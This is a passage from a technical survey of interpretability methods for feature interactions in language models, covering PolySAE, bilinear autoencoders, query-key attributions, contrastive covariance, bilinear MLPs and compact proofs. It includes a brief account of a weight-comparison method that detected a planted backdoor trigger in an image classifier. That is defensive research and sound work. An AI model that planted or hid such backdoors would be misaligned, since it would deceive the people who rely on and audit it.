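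It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the product terms, because PolySAE changes the linear part of the decoder too, routing it through P and keeping the rows of P perpendicular. In GPT-2 Small, requiring perpendicular rows raised F1 by 2.9 points without adding parameters. The ablations don't include a version with the new linear part but no products, which seems to me the most important missing control.

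The reconstruction results are harder to reconcile with the original argument. PolySAE can represent everything that an ordinary SAE can, so it should have reconstructed activations better if they contained many combinations that a linear decoder misses. Its error was higher than the ordinary SAE's in seven of the twelve comparisons, lower in three and equal in two. Loss recovered differed by at most 0.003. Training may have failed to find a better solution, or the ordinary SAE may have stored the common combinations as separate features. Either way, the experiments don't show that a linear decoder loses a significant part of the activation.

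PolySAE's interaction strengths correlate far less with co-occurrence than the covariance of ordinary SAE features does, but this comparison is also inconclusive. The covariance of two feature activations, u₁ and u₂, is the average of u₁u₂ minus the product of their averages. For rare features, the product of the averages is tiny, and u₁u₂ is zero on tokens where either feature is inactive, so covariance depends on co-occurrence almost by construction. Interaction strength depends only on weights, so a fairer baseline would also be computed from weights, such as the overlap between two feature directions in the ordinary SAE.

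Koromilas and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini judge the pairs. Of about 50 million pairs, some 292,000 had a non-negligible interaction strength, and GPT-4o-mini scored 70,000 of these on how well sentences in which both features were active matched the combined concept. About 12% scored above 0.9. But a sentence in which "football" and "conference" are both active will probably be about a football conference, regardless of how the decoder handles the pair. The 12% is difficult to interpret without scores for pairs that occur together equally often but have a low interaction strength.

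### The steering test

The steering test covered 27 concepts, with 12 prompts for each. Koromilas and colleagues took two features related to a concept, added their directions to the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, and checked how highly the model ranked the target word. With PolySAE's features, the rank improved on 230 of the 324 prompts and got worse on 3. PolySAE's features gave a better average rank than ordinary SAE features for 21 of the 27 concepts.

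In one example, the model had to name a controversial cross-border pipeline. Without steering, it continued with "Trans-Pacific Partnership". When steered with the ordinary SAE's "Canada" and "oil" directions, it wrote "Trans Mountain pipeline", and with PolySAE's directions it wrote "Keystone XL".

The added vector was d₁ + d₂, the sum of the two ordinary feature directions, with nothing from the quadratic term. The test therefore shows that PolySAE learned useful directions for single features, but not whether its interaction vectors affect the model. If anything, it suggests that adding the "Canada" and "oil" directions can be enough for the later layers to produce "Keystone". A direct test would add only the cross-term vector for the pair and compare its effect with that of a random vector of the same length.

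### Bilinear autoencoders

PolySAE multiplies features after the encoder has found them. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, put the multiplication into the encoder instead. Each entry in their dictionary takes two weighted sums of the activation h and multiplies them:

strength = (l · h) × (r · h)

With h = (3, 1), l = (1, 0) and r = (0, 1), the strength is 3 · 1 = 3. The strength is zero if either coordinate of h is zero, so the entry works like an AND.

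The autoencoder reconstructs the table of all products of two coordinates of h, rather than h itself. For h = (3, 1), the table contains 9, 3, 3 and 1. The opposite activation, (−3, −1), has the same table, so the method can't distinguish the two.

This table pairs coordinates of the activation. A bilinear entry combines two recognisable features only if l and r align with those features, which the training objective doesn't require. PolySAE's interaction strengths are easier to label because they are defined on pairs of features.

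The bilinear approach is better suited to concepts that occupy several dimensions. In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) applied it to a 0.8-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5. Their simplest dictionary entries are squares of a single reading, (w · h)², and their composite entries are weighted sums of several squares. Composite entries gave a lower reconstruction error than simple ones in every tested layer. One composite entry arranged uses of the word "drug" between coffee, smoking and alcohol.

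However, a composite entry doesn't have to contain an interaction. For two features with perpendicular directions, the sum of their squared strengths is additive. For example, strengths of 3 and 1 contribute 9 and 1, for a total of 10. An interaction requires a product of the two strengths, which a difference of squares can produce, as in the formula for 4u₁u₂.

The geometry the method finds also depends on the form the researchers impose. Five dimensions described most composite entries well. When Dooms and colleagues let each entry combine any number of squares, the reconstruction improved again, but most entries then used almost all dimensions.

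Individual entries agreed by only 15% to 50% between autoencoders with different sparsity penalties, but the space the entries covered together agreed by more than 90% when the penalties were similar. Ordinary SAEs with different seeds show a similar pattern. Neither paper tests whether removing an entry changes the language model's behaviour, which Dooms and colleagues call the most useful next step.

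### Feature identity and feature integration

In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) proposes that activations contain information about both which concepts are present (feature identity) and how they combine (feature integration). For example, "surprise" and "birthday" together suggest joy, while "surprise" and "diagnosis" suggest anxiety.

To separate them, Claflin first trained an SAE with 50,000 features on a middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B. A second model, called a neural factorization machine, then used the SAE's features to predict its reconstruction error. This model has a linear part and a part for products of features. Like PolySAE, the product part starts from the square of a weighted sum, but it then subtracts each feature's own square:

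½ [(au₁ + bu₂)² − (au₁)² − (bu₂)²] = ab·u₁u₂

This leaves only the interaction. (The paper's formula halves only the first square, which is probably a mistake.) Finally, a second SAE broke the product part's internal values into 7,500 "integration features".

The factorization machine reduced the reconstruction error by 23.4%. In a later version that trained the SAE and the factorization machine together, the error was 41.3% lower than with an SAE alone. The language model's predictions were also closer to the original ones when it ran on the reconstruction, and KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference, fell by about half.

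These numbers are weaker evidence for interactions than they seem, because most of the improvement came from the linear part. It accounted for 95.5% of the first improvement. In the joint version, the linear part alone reduced KL divergence by 50.9%, the product part alone by 8.6%, and both together by 51.9%, so adding products of features to the linear part gained one percentage point.

The linear part can't represent interactions. It multiplies each feature by a fixed vector and adds the results, as the SAE's decoder already does, and the sum of two linear decoders is another linear decoder. The linear part's large contribution more likely reflects a weak baseline. In the first comparison, Claflin restricted the SAE to its 250 strongest features, so the linear part may mostly have restored what this restriction removed.

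Claflin tested whether an integration feature affects behaviour by choosing the one that responded most strongly to differences in formality and emotion between texts. Claflin then set this feature to several multiples of its normal value and measured the logits of four groups of words, including formal, neutral words such as "therefore" and casual, emotional words such as "totally". The effect of formality on the change in logits depended on emotion (p = 0.027). Changing the linear part produced no such pattern.

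This experiment tests the product part causally, and neither PolySAE nor the bilinear autoencoders have such a test. But formality and emotion are properties of the output words here. The experiment doesn't switch a "formal" feature and an "emotional" feature on and off inside the model, so it doesn't measure their second difference. It also covers only one hand-picked feature in one model, and a p-value of 0.027 is modest evidence after a search through 7,500 candidates. The integration features are also hard to interpret. Claflin found that the tokens that activated them most were mostly words like "that" or closing brackets.

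### From a product term to a composition

A dictionary can learn a large product term for "star" and "coffee" even when the network only adds the two features, so the term alone is not enough to conclude that the model composes them.

In a two-dimensional example, "star" has direction (1, 0) and "coffee" has direction (−0.6, 0.8). When both are present at strength 1, the activation is exactly their sum, (0.4, 0.8). An encoder that projects the activation onto each feature's direction, with no bias, gives a reading of 1 for either feature alone. When both are present, interference reduces each reading to 0.4. The linear decoder then returns 0.4 · (1, 0) + 0.4 · (−0.6, 0.8) = (0.16, 0.32), which is much smaller than the correct (0.4, 0.8).

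A product term can fix this. The product of the readings is 0.4 · 0.4 = 0.16 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. If the decoder multiplies this product by the vector (1.5, 3) and adds the result, (0.24, 0.48), the reconstruction is exact. The dictionary has then learned a strong interaction between two features that the network simply adds. A better encoder would solve the problem for two features in two dimensions, but some interference is unavoidable when features outnumber dimensions.

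Even if the activation does contain an extra "brand" vector, the model could have looked it up directly from the name "Starbucks" rather than computing it from "star" and "coffee". Later layers also may not use the vector.

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, uses coloured shapes to illustrate the general point. If later layers use colour and shape separately, a dictionary with that product structure matches the model better than one with an entry for "blue square". A researcher could build this structure into the dictionary, but couldn't tell from the activations alone whether it was the right one. The essay distinguishes features of the activations, which describe statistical patterns in the data, from features of the model, which the model uses in its computations. It recommends also using information from other layers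 or from the weights.

For "Starbucks", one could start at an earlier layer where "star" and "coffee" are already active, remove each feature alone and then both, and compute the second difference of the "brand" component at the later layer. If this difference is close to zero, "brand" came from somewhere else.

The next experiment would remove only the pair's cross-term vector from the later activation, leaving both single features and the reconstruction error in place. If the model composes the features and uses the result, removing this vector should make the model less likely to continue as if the text were about a coffee chain. Removing a random vector of the same length should have much less effect. Adding the cross-term vector to a sentence about coffee under the stars should make a coffee-chain continuation more likely. In the interference example, the cross-term vector (1.5, 3) points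 in the same direction as the sum of the two features, so removing it would only weaken "star" and "coffee".

PolySAE's decoder uses the same 64 vectors for all pairs, so it makes a prediction even for a pair it has never seen. This allows a test that an ordinary SAE doesn't. One could leave out every training example in which "star" and "coffee" are both active, then check whether the predicted vector improves the reconstruction of those examples. A decoder that has only memorised corrections for familiar pairs should fail.

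## Reading pairwise interactions from the weights

PolySAE's product terms are part of the dictionary, so only further experiments can show whether the language model combines the same features. Feature combinations are easier to study in attention heads, because the heads multiply features themselves. The score that determines how strongly one position attends to another is a sum of products of two features, and the head's weights set the size of each product.

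### Bilinear forms

A bilinear form turns two vectors x and y into one number:

s = xᵀMy

M is a fixed matrix, and s is linear in each vector as long as the other stays the same. Suppose x is a sum of features with strengths uᵢ and directions dᵢ, and y is a sum of features with strengths vⱼ and directions eⱼ. Multiplying out gives

s = Σ uᵢ vⱼ cᵢⱼ, with cᵢⱼ = dᵢᵀMeⱼ

where the sum runs over all pairs of one feature from x and one from y. The coefficient cᵢⱼ depends only on the weights and the two directions. If "first name" has strength 2 in x, "title" has strength 3 in y, and their coefficient is 0.5, the pair adds 2 · 3 · 0.5 = 3 to s.

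That 3 is also the pair's second difference, whatever other features are present, whereas in a ReLU neuron the second difference depends on the bias and on everything else that contributes to the neuron's input. In a bilinear form, two features that are both in x don't interact, and no interaction involves more than two features. A table of coefficients therefore fully describes how the form combines features.

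For the small crosscoder with 1,536 features, this table has about 2.4 million entries per head. With 20 features active at each of two positions, only 400 entries contribute to a given score.

### Query-key attributions

The score in an attention head is a bilinear form. Apart from a constant scaling factor,

score = (W_Q h_q)ᵀ(W_K h_k) = h_qᵀ(W_QᵀW_K)h_k

where h_q is the activation at the position that attends, h_k is the activation at a position it may attend to, and W_Q and W_K are the head's query and key weights. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, used this to fill the gap that frozen attention leaves in attribution graphs. They write each activation as a sum of SAE features, a bias and the reconstruction error, and then multiply out. Each resulting term is a query-key attribution, and the terms add up to the score.

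The sum is exact even if the SAE is poor, because the error terms contain whatever the features miss. But a poor SAE leaves more of the score in those error terms, which nobody can label.

The researchers again treat layer normalisation as linear for the given prompt. Many models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, so a pair of features has a different coefficient at each distance between query and key.

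### Finding the heads that matter

A large model has many heads, and most of them have little to do with any particular answer. Kamath and colleagues find the relevant ones with head loadings, which divide an edge of the attribution graph among the heads that carry it. For a source feature s at one position and a target feature t at another,

loading of head h = aₛ aₜ (vₜᵀ O_h V_h vₛ) · A_h

Here aₛ and aₜ are the strengths of the two features, vₛ and vₜ are their directions, O_h and V_h are the head's value-output weights, and A_h is the attention from the target's position to the source's. Suppose the strengths are 2 and 1. A head with a bracketed term of 0.5 and an attention of 0.9 has a loading of 0.9. A second head with a bracketed term of 0.8 and an attention of 0.05 has a loading of 0.08. The edge runs mainly through the first head, so its query-key attributions are the ones worth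 reading.

If the two features are several layers apart, information can also travel through chains of heads, and the number of chains grows exponentially with the number of layers. The researchers avoid this by training an SAE on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. But this gives up the linear path through the MLP layers that transcoders provide, and the part of the graph that passes through those layers may hold only for the prompt being analysed.

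### Aunt Sally, multiple choice and bananas

The attribution graph for the Aunt Sally text did not explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku attended to "Sally". The query-key attributions show that the relevant heads look for any name and also specifically for the name of an aunt or uncle.

To test this, Kamath and colleagues chose heads with high loadings (between 3% and 10% of all heads) and removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally" from only the key side of these heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead. This required so many heads partly because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. When the attention of all other heads was frozen, fewer than half as many were enough.

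The attributions also explain how the token "Sally" comes to carry information about aunts. In an earlier set of heads, "first name" features at "Sally" interact with "title preceding name" features at "Aunt", and these heads copy the information to "Sally".

Attention rarely depends on only one pair of features. For example, when the text mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later repeats "Aunt Mary", the model predicts "Sue". A query feature for "Mary" interacts with a key feature for "token after Mary", and "name of aunt/uncle" features on the query and key sides interact separately. The cross terms, which pair a query feature from one interaction with a key feature from the other, are weak.

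For the multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the relevant heads respond to "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B, which says 1945. Part of the attention score comes from the query-side bias, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context, and more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. The researchers weakened the "correct answer" features on option B and, in further runs, also injected them into option A or C. The resulting changes in the model's answer supported this explanation. The researchers could not fully trace how the model recognises 1945 as correct, because reconstruction errors obscured the inputs from other tokens.

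The clearest example of a model relying on an interaction is its answer to a yes-or-no question about whether a banana is yellow. Kamath and colleagues found that one group of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and another group does so when they don't. The interaction between "yellow" and "banana" has positive coefficients in the first group and negative ones in the second, and the signs are reversed for "red" and "banana". Replacing some of the "yellow" with "red" on the query side of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". Kamath and colleagues had expected the model to work out a banana's colour first and then compare it with the stated one, but they found no clear evidence of this. A list of the features at the two positions would include a colour and a fruit in both cases, but wouldn't show whether they match.

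### Softmax competition

Query-key attributions explain attention scores, but the model uses attention weights, which softmax computes from all the scores together. Suppose a head can attend to two positions, and the query contains feature A at strength 2 and feature B at strength 1. Feature A adds 2 to the score for position 1 and 0 to the score for position 2, while feature B adds 0.5 to the score for position 1 and 2 to the score for position 2.

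| Query features present | Score of position 1 | Score of position 2 | Attention to position 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2.5 | 2 | 0.62 |
| A only | 2 | 0 | 0.88 |
| B only | 0.5 | 2 | 0.18 |
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

B adds to position 1's score but adds more to the competing position's score, so removing B raises the attention to position 1 from 0.62 to 0.88. A researcher who looked only at the attributions for position 1 would get the sign of B's effect on the attention wrong.

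The scores are additive in A and B because both features are on the query side. The attention weights are not additive, and their second difference of 0.62 − 0.88 − 0.18 + 0.50 = 0.06 comes entirely from softmax.

With two positions, the logarithm of the ratio of the attention weights still decomposes exactly, since it equals the difference between the scores. A contributes 2 − 0 = 2 to it and B contributes 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, for a total of 0.5. With more positions, the effect of removing a feature depends on its contributions c₁, c₂ and so on to all the scores:

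new A₁ = A₁e^(−c₁) / (A₁e^(−c₁) + A₂e^(−c₂) + …)

For B, this gives 0.378 / (0.378 + 0.051) = 0.88, as in the table. The formula is exact for one feature, but the combined effect of several features isn't the sum of their separate effects. It also shows that a feature that adds the same amount to every score has no effect on attention, even if its attributions are the largest in the list.

Kamath and colleagues can compute the contributions at every position, but they have no automatic way to pick out the competing contributions that matter. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) face the same problem with *HeadVis*, their interactive tool for studying attention heads. They point out that a head could attend to one kind of token if it is present and otherwise to another, by giving the preferred kind a higher score. Examining one pair of positions at a time would miss such a rule.

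### Average and input-specific terms

Some of a head's behaviour hardly depends on the text. A head may always favour the previous few tokens, for example. *Interactions between crosscoder features* separates this from the rest by computing the average activation at each position in the sequence and training the crosscoder on deviations from the average. Queries and keys then each have an average part and a specific part, so the score has four terms:

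- average query with average key, which shows where the head usually looks
- average query with specific key, which shows the tokens it favours regardless of the query
- specific query with average key, which shows queries that raise scores in general
- specific query with specific key, which contains the interactions between features on this input

Suppose queries and keys are single numbers. The average query is 1, and this input adds 2. The average key is 3 at both positions, and the input adds 1 at position 1 and nothing at position 2. The score of position 1 is (1 + 2)(3 + 1) = 3 + 1 + 6 + 2 = 12, with the terms in the order of the list. The score of position 2 is 3 + 0 + 6 + 0 = 9. The largest term, 6, is the same for both positions, so softmax cancels it. The specific-query and specific-key term accounts for 2 of the difference of 3 between the scores. In real heads, the specific-query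 and average-key term is usually quite uniform across positions too, so softmax mostly cancels it.

The paper then expands the last term into pairs of crosscoder features, scaling each feature by its average strength when active so that the coefficients are comparable. The coefficients are sparse. In an example with two positions in one text, a single pair is much stronger than all the others. This suggests that a short list of pairs might approximate an attention layer well. However, the paper doesn't report how many pairs each head needs or how removing the weak ones affects the model's predictions.

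A study of a much smaller model suggests that sparsity on one input doesn't make the whole model sparse. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) expanded a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs. These include the bilinear coefficients of the attention scores. Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect on the model's output raised the loss by only 0.01. Removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1, but still left about 50 million weights.

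The size of a weight was also a poor guide to its importance. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Turner and colleagues attribute such weights to superposition, in which fitting many connections into few dimensions also creates connections that serve no purpose. A coefficient computed from the weights is exact, but data is needed to find out whether the two features ever occur together and whether their product affects the output.

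### From one prompt to a head's general behaviour

Luger and colleagues used query-key attributions to study attention heads across a broad range of text. They found that the head that selects multiple-choice answers does something more general, since none of the texts on which it was most active was a multiple-choice question. It seems to match features that mark content as relevant with features that indicate the model is about to repeat such content. These features are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, but the head's key weights map them close together.

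Attributions on individual examples don't necessarily reveal the general rule. The model splits years such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and one head attends from the second part back to the first. The attributions pair a feature for the first part with one for the second, which suggests that the head does this for all years from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tried every year, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

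Another head attends from a place to others that don't belong with it. The researchers wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the cities is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. Countries and their own cities have somewhat similar directions in the residual stream, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17. Applying the head's query and key weights changes the similarity to −0.47, compared with about 0 for countries and foreign cities.

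This explained why "Ivory", from "Ivory Coast", attended to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. The strongest pair was an "Ivory Coast" query feature and a "Zambian" key feature, which an earlier head had copied to "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08. But the median for 51 other African countries was 0.27, so a mismatch between countries accounts for only part of the original attention. Luger and colleagues also found many examples that don't clearly fit the pattern.

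### Contrastive covariance

Query-key attributions require a feature dictionary. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start instead from a property that a person wants to find, such as whether a word belongs to the category that the prompt asks about. They collect queries together with keys that match in this property and keys that don't, and keep everything else as similar as possible. Then they compute

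ΔC = average of qkᵀ for matching keys − average of qkᵀ for non-matching keys

Each qkᵀ is a table of products between the entries of a query and a key. Suppose the query and key each have two coordinates that are randomly +1 or −1, and only the first coordinate represents the property. The first coordinates are equal in matching pairs and opposite in non-matching pairs, so their average product is 1 in the first group and −1 in the second. All other products average to zero in both groups because the coordinates are independent. ΔC therefore has a 2 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, which identifies the first coordinate.

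For real heads, a singular value decomposition breaks ΔC into pairs of query and key directions, ordered by importance. The number of pairs needed to account for 99% of the sum of ΔC's squared entries is an estimate of how many dimensions the property occupies. In small attention heads trained on an artificial task, the estimates were correct as long as the head had room for all the properties. When a head didn't have enough room, it stored the properties in superposition and the estimates were wrong.

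Lee and colleagues then applied the method to Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. Some attention heads in these models attend to the items in a list that belong to a requested category, such as fruits. Each of the first five categories they tested occupied a single dimension. When they swapped the keys' components in these five dimensions between two items, such as a fruit and an animal, much of the attention moved from one item to the other. Some of it did not move, so these heads also use information that the method had not found.

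Other heads find the right box after a text such as "the jam is in box Z". They use the items' order of appearance, which took two or three dimensions, and the identity of the item, which took nine or ten. Swapping either component alone moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it.

Because scores are linear in the query, one can split the query into an order part, an identity part and a remainder, and compute how much each contributes to a score. The remainder's contribution is the part of the score that is still unexplained. If the order and identity directions overlap, the contributions depend on which part one removes first. The method also finds only properties that someone thought to look for, and these may not be the units that the model uses.

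It is still unclear how many dimensions a typical head uses. In *On attention heads and bilinear forms*, O'Desky (2026) summarises each head's bilinear form as a point in a three-dimensional space and finds that trained heads lie close to rank-one forms, which multiply a single reading of the query position by a single reading of the key position. But the summary discards most of the matrix, and the box-finding heads clearly need more than one such product.

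### Rules for attention features

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) turn the coefficients into human-readable rules in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*. They trained an SAE on the output of every attention head in GPT-2 Small and looked for the input features that activate each output feature. An input feature can attract attention through its query-key coefficients, and it can also raise or lower the output feature through the value-output weights.

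If it does both and raises the output feature, the result is a skip-gram rule, such as "If" followed somewhere later by "then". For each output feature, the researchers considered 100 key features and, for each of those, 100 query features, giving 10,000 candidate pairs. About 100 rules were enough to describe most output features well, although later layers were harder. The test was fairly easy, since the rules had to distinguish the 100 texts with the highest activations from 100 random texts on which the feature was inactive.

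Softmax competition creates two other kinds of rule. Friedman and colleagues call one of these an absence rule. For example, a Canadian city followed by "speaks" might promote "English", but "Montreal" can attract the attention instead and suppress that answer. They found absence rules in more than a quarter of the first-layer features they examined. People who label a feature by reading the texts that activate it can easily miss these rules, because those texts exclude the cases where the feature is suppressed.

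Competition between tokens can also make an attention head count them. Suppose n tokens each raise an output feature by 1, m tokens each lower it by 1, and all of them get the same attention score. Averaging over them gives (n − m)/(n + m). After a ReLU, the feature is active only if the tokens that raise it outnumber those that lower it. For example, if three tokens raise it and two lower it, its strength is 0.2. The researchers found a few examples of counting in GPT-2 Small. A table of pair coefficients contains everything needed to derive such a rule, but the rule appears only when all positions are combined.

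### Bilinear MLP layers

The MLP layers of ordinary models have no exact table of pairwise coefficients, because their neurons apply a nonlinear function such as ReLU. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, studied models in which each hidden unit multiplies two weighted sums of the same input instead:

unit output = (w · x)(v · x)

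The bilinear autoencoders described earlier use the same product to analyse a finished model's activations. Here it is part of the model itself. To study one output direction, such as that of a feature in the next layer's dictionary, one adds up the units' contributions:

output along the chosen direction = xᵀQx, with Q = Σ r · ½(wvᵀ + vwᵀ)

The sum runs over all hidden units, and r is how much each unit's output vector adds along the chosen direction. Pearce and colleagues call Q an interaction matrix. If the input is a sum of features with strengths uᵢ and directions dᵢ, the second difference of features i and j is 2uᵢuⱼdᵢᵀQdⱼ. Unlike an attention score between two positions, the output also contains squared terms, uᵢ²dᵢᵀQdᵢ, which are the effects of single features.

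Suppose a unit multiplies the strength of "first name", at (1, 0), by the strength of "past tense", at (0, 1), and adds the product to the output. Q then has zeros on its diagonal and ½ in both off-diagonal entries. With strengths of 3 and 1, the output is 2 · 3 · 1 · ½ = 3, and it is 0 if only one of the features is present.

Q can have millions of entries in a large model, so the researchers look for its most important eigenvectors. These are perpendicular directions in which the output is a weighted sum of squares, without any cross terms. In the example, the eigenvectors point along (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the output becomes

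¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

When only "first name" is active, at strength 3, the squares contribute 2.25 and −2.25 and cancel. If "past tense" is also active, at strength 1, they contribute 4 and −1, which again add up to 3.

Pearce and colleagues found nearly the same structure in a six-layer model trained on children's stories. One output feature is active on negations such as "not" and promotes positive words such as "good" when the text says that something isn't bad. Features for negative sentiment and features for negation interact strongly and positively with each other but have almost no effect alone. Q has one large positive eigenvalue, 0.62, and one large negative one, −0.66. The two corresponding eigenvectors alone predicted the feature's strength with a correlation of 0.66. The researchers say they hand-picked this example.

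In broader tests on three language models with up to 16 layers, two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75 for most output features. That is impressive for so few directions, but a correlation of 0.75 leaves about 44% of the variance unexplained. These results are also only for inputs on which the output feature was active, and correlations were generally lower on other inputs.

Using eigenvectors as coordinates removes the interactions from the description. In the small example, the new coordinates are the sum and the difference of "first name" and "past tense", which are harder to label than the original features. The eigenvectors also usually differ between output directions. The coefficients between known features are more useful for explaining how a model combines them, and the eigenvectors mainly show how many directions matter.

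### The cost of building models this way

None of this applies exactly to today's large language models. Their gated layers also multiply two linear functions of the input, but one first passes through a nonlinear function. In SwiGLU, this nonlinear function leaves large positive values almost unchanged and reduces large negative ones to nearly zero, so the effective coefficient of a pair changes with the input. According to the survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), such gated layers remain the default in deployed models, so a bilinear layer "requires training from scratch".

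The drop in performance seems small. Pearce and colleagues found that bilinear layers matched ordinary gated ones for the same training time and did marginally worse for the same amount of data. In *tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant*, Riggs (2026) found that replacing SwiGLU with bilinear layers made almost no difference in models with about 500 million parameters. When Riggs replaced softmax attention as well, the model needed about 4% more data to reach the same loss and had about 10% more parameters. Smaller models did much worse with these changes, possibly because Riggs had started from settings tuned for softmax attention at that size. Riggs's estimate for the new attention ranges from 15% worse to 10% better. These models are tiny compared with the leading ones, so the drop in performance at that scale is unknown.

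Bilinear attention replaces softmax by computing two separate scores for each pair of positions and multiplying them. Unlike with softmax, the weight on one position doesn't depend on the scores of the others. But each term in a weight is now a product of four features, two from the query and two from the key, and the head multiplies it by a fifth from the value. The coefficients are still exact, but they describe interactions among five features rather than pairs.

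Stacking layers has a similar effect. Each additional bilinear MLP layer can double the number of features that a single term multiplies together, so a model with eight layers can have terms with up to 256 features and too many coefficients to list.

Some questions don't require listing the interactions. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) compute the similarity of two such networks layer by layer from their weights. The similarity is 1 only if the networks compute the same function up to a positive factor. In one test, they trained an image classifier to read any house number with a small black diamond as a 9. Comparing outputs on clean images missed this backdoor, but comparing weights detected it and identified the affected digit. They also applied the method to a two-layer language model.

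The comparison treats inputs as random noise rather than as images or text, so it can find a backdoor that no test image triggers. But it also counts differences that never matter on real inputs, such as a changed weight from "IN" to "utions".

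## Compact proofs as a measure of understanding

Readers of a table of interaction coefficients may not understand the model, even if the table is exact. One way to test their understanding is to see what the table lets them guarantee about the model. Anyone can determine a model's accuracy by running it on every possible input, if there are few enough, but someone who knows how the model works should be able to guarantee a similar accuracy with much less computation. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a measurement in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*.

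### Program, argument and record

A compact proof consists of

- a program C, which takes a model's weights and outputs a number
- a general argument Q, which shows that for every model of the given architecture, this number is no higher than the model's true performance
- a record of running C on one particular model

If C outputs b for this model, the argument and the record together prove that

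true performance ≥ b

Performance can be any average score over the inputs. Gross and colleagues used accuracy.

The length of the proof is the number of arithmetic operations needed to run C. Q adds little to the length, because it is much shorter than the list of weights and stays the same for every model. The quality of the proof is the tightness of its bound, which is b divided by the true accuracy.

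Two extreme proofs are always available. A program that outputs 0 for any weights is valid and takes no compute, but its bound is vacuous. A program that runs the model on every input gives the exact accuracy but takes the most compute. One can also run the model on half of the inputs and count the rest as wrong, which guarantees about half the accuracy for half the compute. A proof is evidence of understanding only if it gives a tighter bound than running the model on a fraction of the inputs would give for the same compute.

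C may also receive a hint, such as a label for each neuron. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) require C's output to be a valid bound even if the hint is false. Otherwise the hint could be a claim that the accuracy is 100%.

The measure ignores the work of finding the proof. Showing that 8,633 is not a prime number may take many attempts at division, but once the factors 89 and 97 are known, a single multiplication confirms it. Similarly, a researcher may study a network for months, but only the work of checking the resulting proof counts. Jason Gross told Filan (2025), in *40*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, that compact proofs are quick to check but not necessarily easy to find. Ignoring the search is reasonable for a measure of understanding, because the months of study produce the explanation but are not part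 of it. Training the dictionary would likewise not count when measuring a proof built from a crosscoder.

### Assuming the worst about what is left over

An explanation never covers every detail of the weights, and a proof's guarantee has to hold even if the unexplained parts do as much damage as possible on some input. The proof therefore needs a worst-case ablation of those parts, which Gross and colleagues call a pessimal ablation, rather than an ordinary one.

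Suppose the explained part of a model puts the right answer ahead by 3 logits on some input, and the unexplained part changes this lead by only 0.1. If a quick calculation shows that the unexplained part can change the lead by at most 2, the input counts as correct. If the best quick calculation shows only that the change is at most 4, the input counts as wrong, even though the model gets it right. Improving the bound requires more computation or learning something about the unexplained part.

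### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues tested the idea on transformers with one layer, one attention head, and no MLP layer or layer normalisation. The input is four numbers from 0 to 63, and the model should output the largest. They trained 151 of these models from different random seeds, with an average accuracy of 99.92%.

All the models learned roughly the same algorithm. Each increase of 1 in a number raises its attention score by about 1.24, which multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4. The head then copies what it attends to. For the input 5, 20, 23, 11, the number 23 gets about 41 times the weight of 20, or 98% of the attention. Close numbers are harder to separate, so for the input 22, 22, 23, 22, the weight on 23 is 3.4 / (3.4 + 3), or only about 53%.

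The scores are a bilinear form of the kind described in the previous section, so they can be written as a table with a row for each possible last number and a column for each number the head might attend to. In the singular value decomposition of this table, the first component is about 620 times larger than the second. This component is nearly constant across query numbers, so the last number hardly affects where the head attends. Measured by second differences, the query number and the key number barely interact.

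The order of the numbers also hardly matters, and neither does the direct path, which carries the last number to the output without going through the attention head.

### Brute force and the cubic proof

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies, which use different amounts of this explanation. These four show the main trade-off:

| Proof | What the program enumerates | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
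|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | all 16,777,216 inputs | about 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | triples of numbers | about 2²⁵ | 0.9531 |
| Sub-cubic | pairs of numbers | about 2²¹ | 0.702 |
| Sub-cubic without the averaging trick | pairs of numbers | about 2²¹ | 0.349 |

The brute-force proof uses no understanding of the model and gives its exact accuracy. The published count of 2⁴⁷ operations seems too high, since it would mean about 8 million operations per input for a model with roughly 8,000 parameters. A count near 2⁴⁰ would be more plausible, but even then the cubic proof takes about 30,000 times fewer operations.

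The cubic proof divides the model into an attention score, a copying step and a direct path, and uses the fact that the order of the numbers hardly matters. The program considers only inputs that contain the largest number, the last number and copies of at most one other number. If the model is right on the relevant inputs of this type, it is also right on inputs that mix several other numbers.

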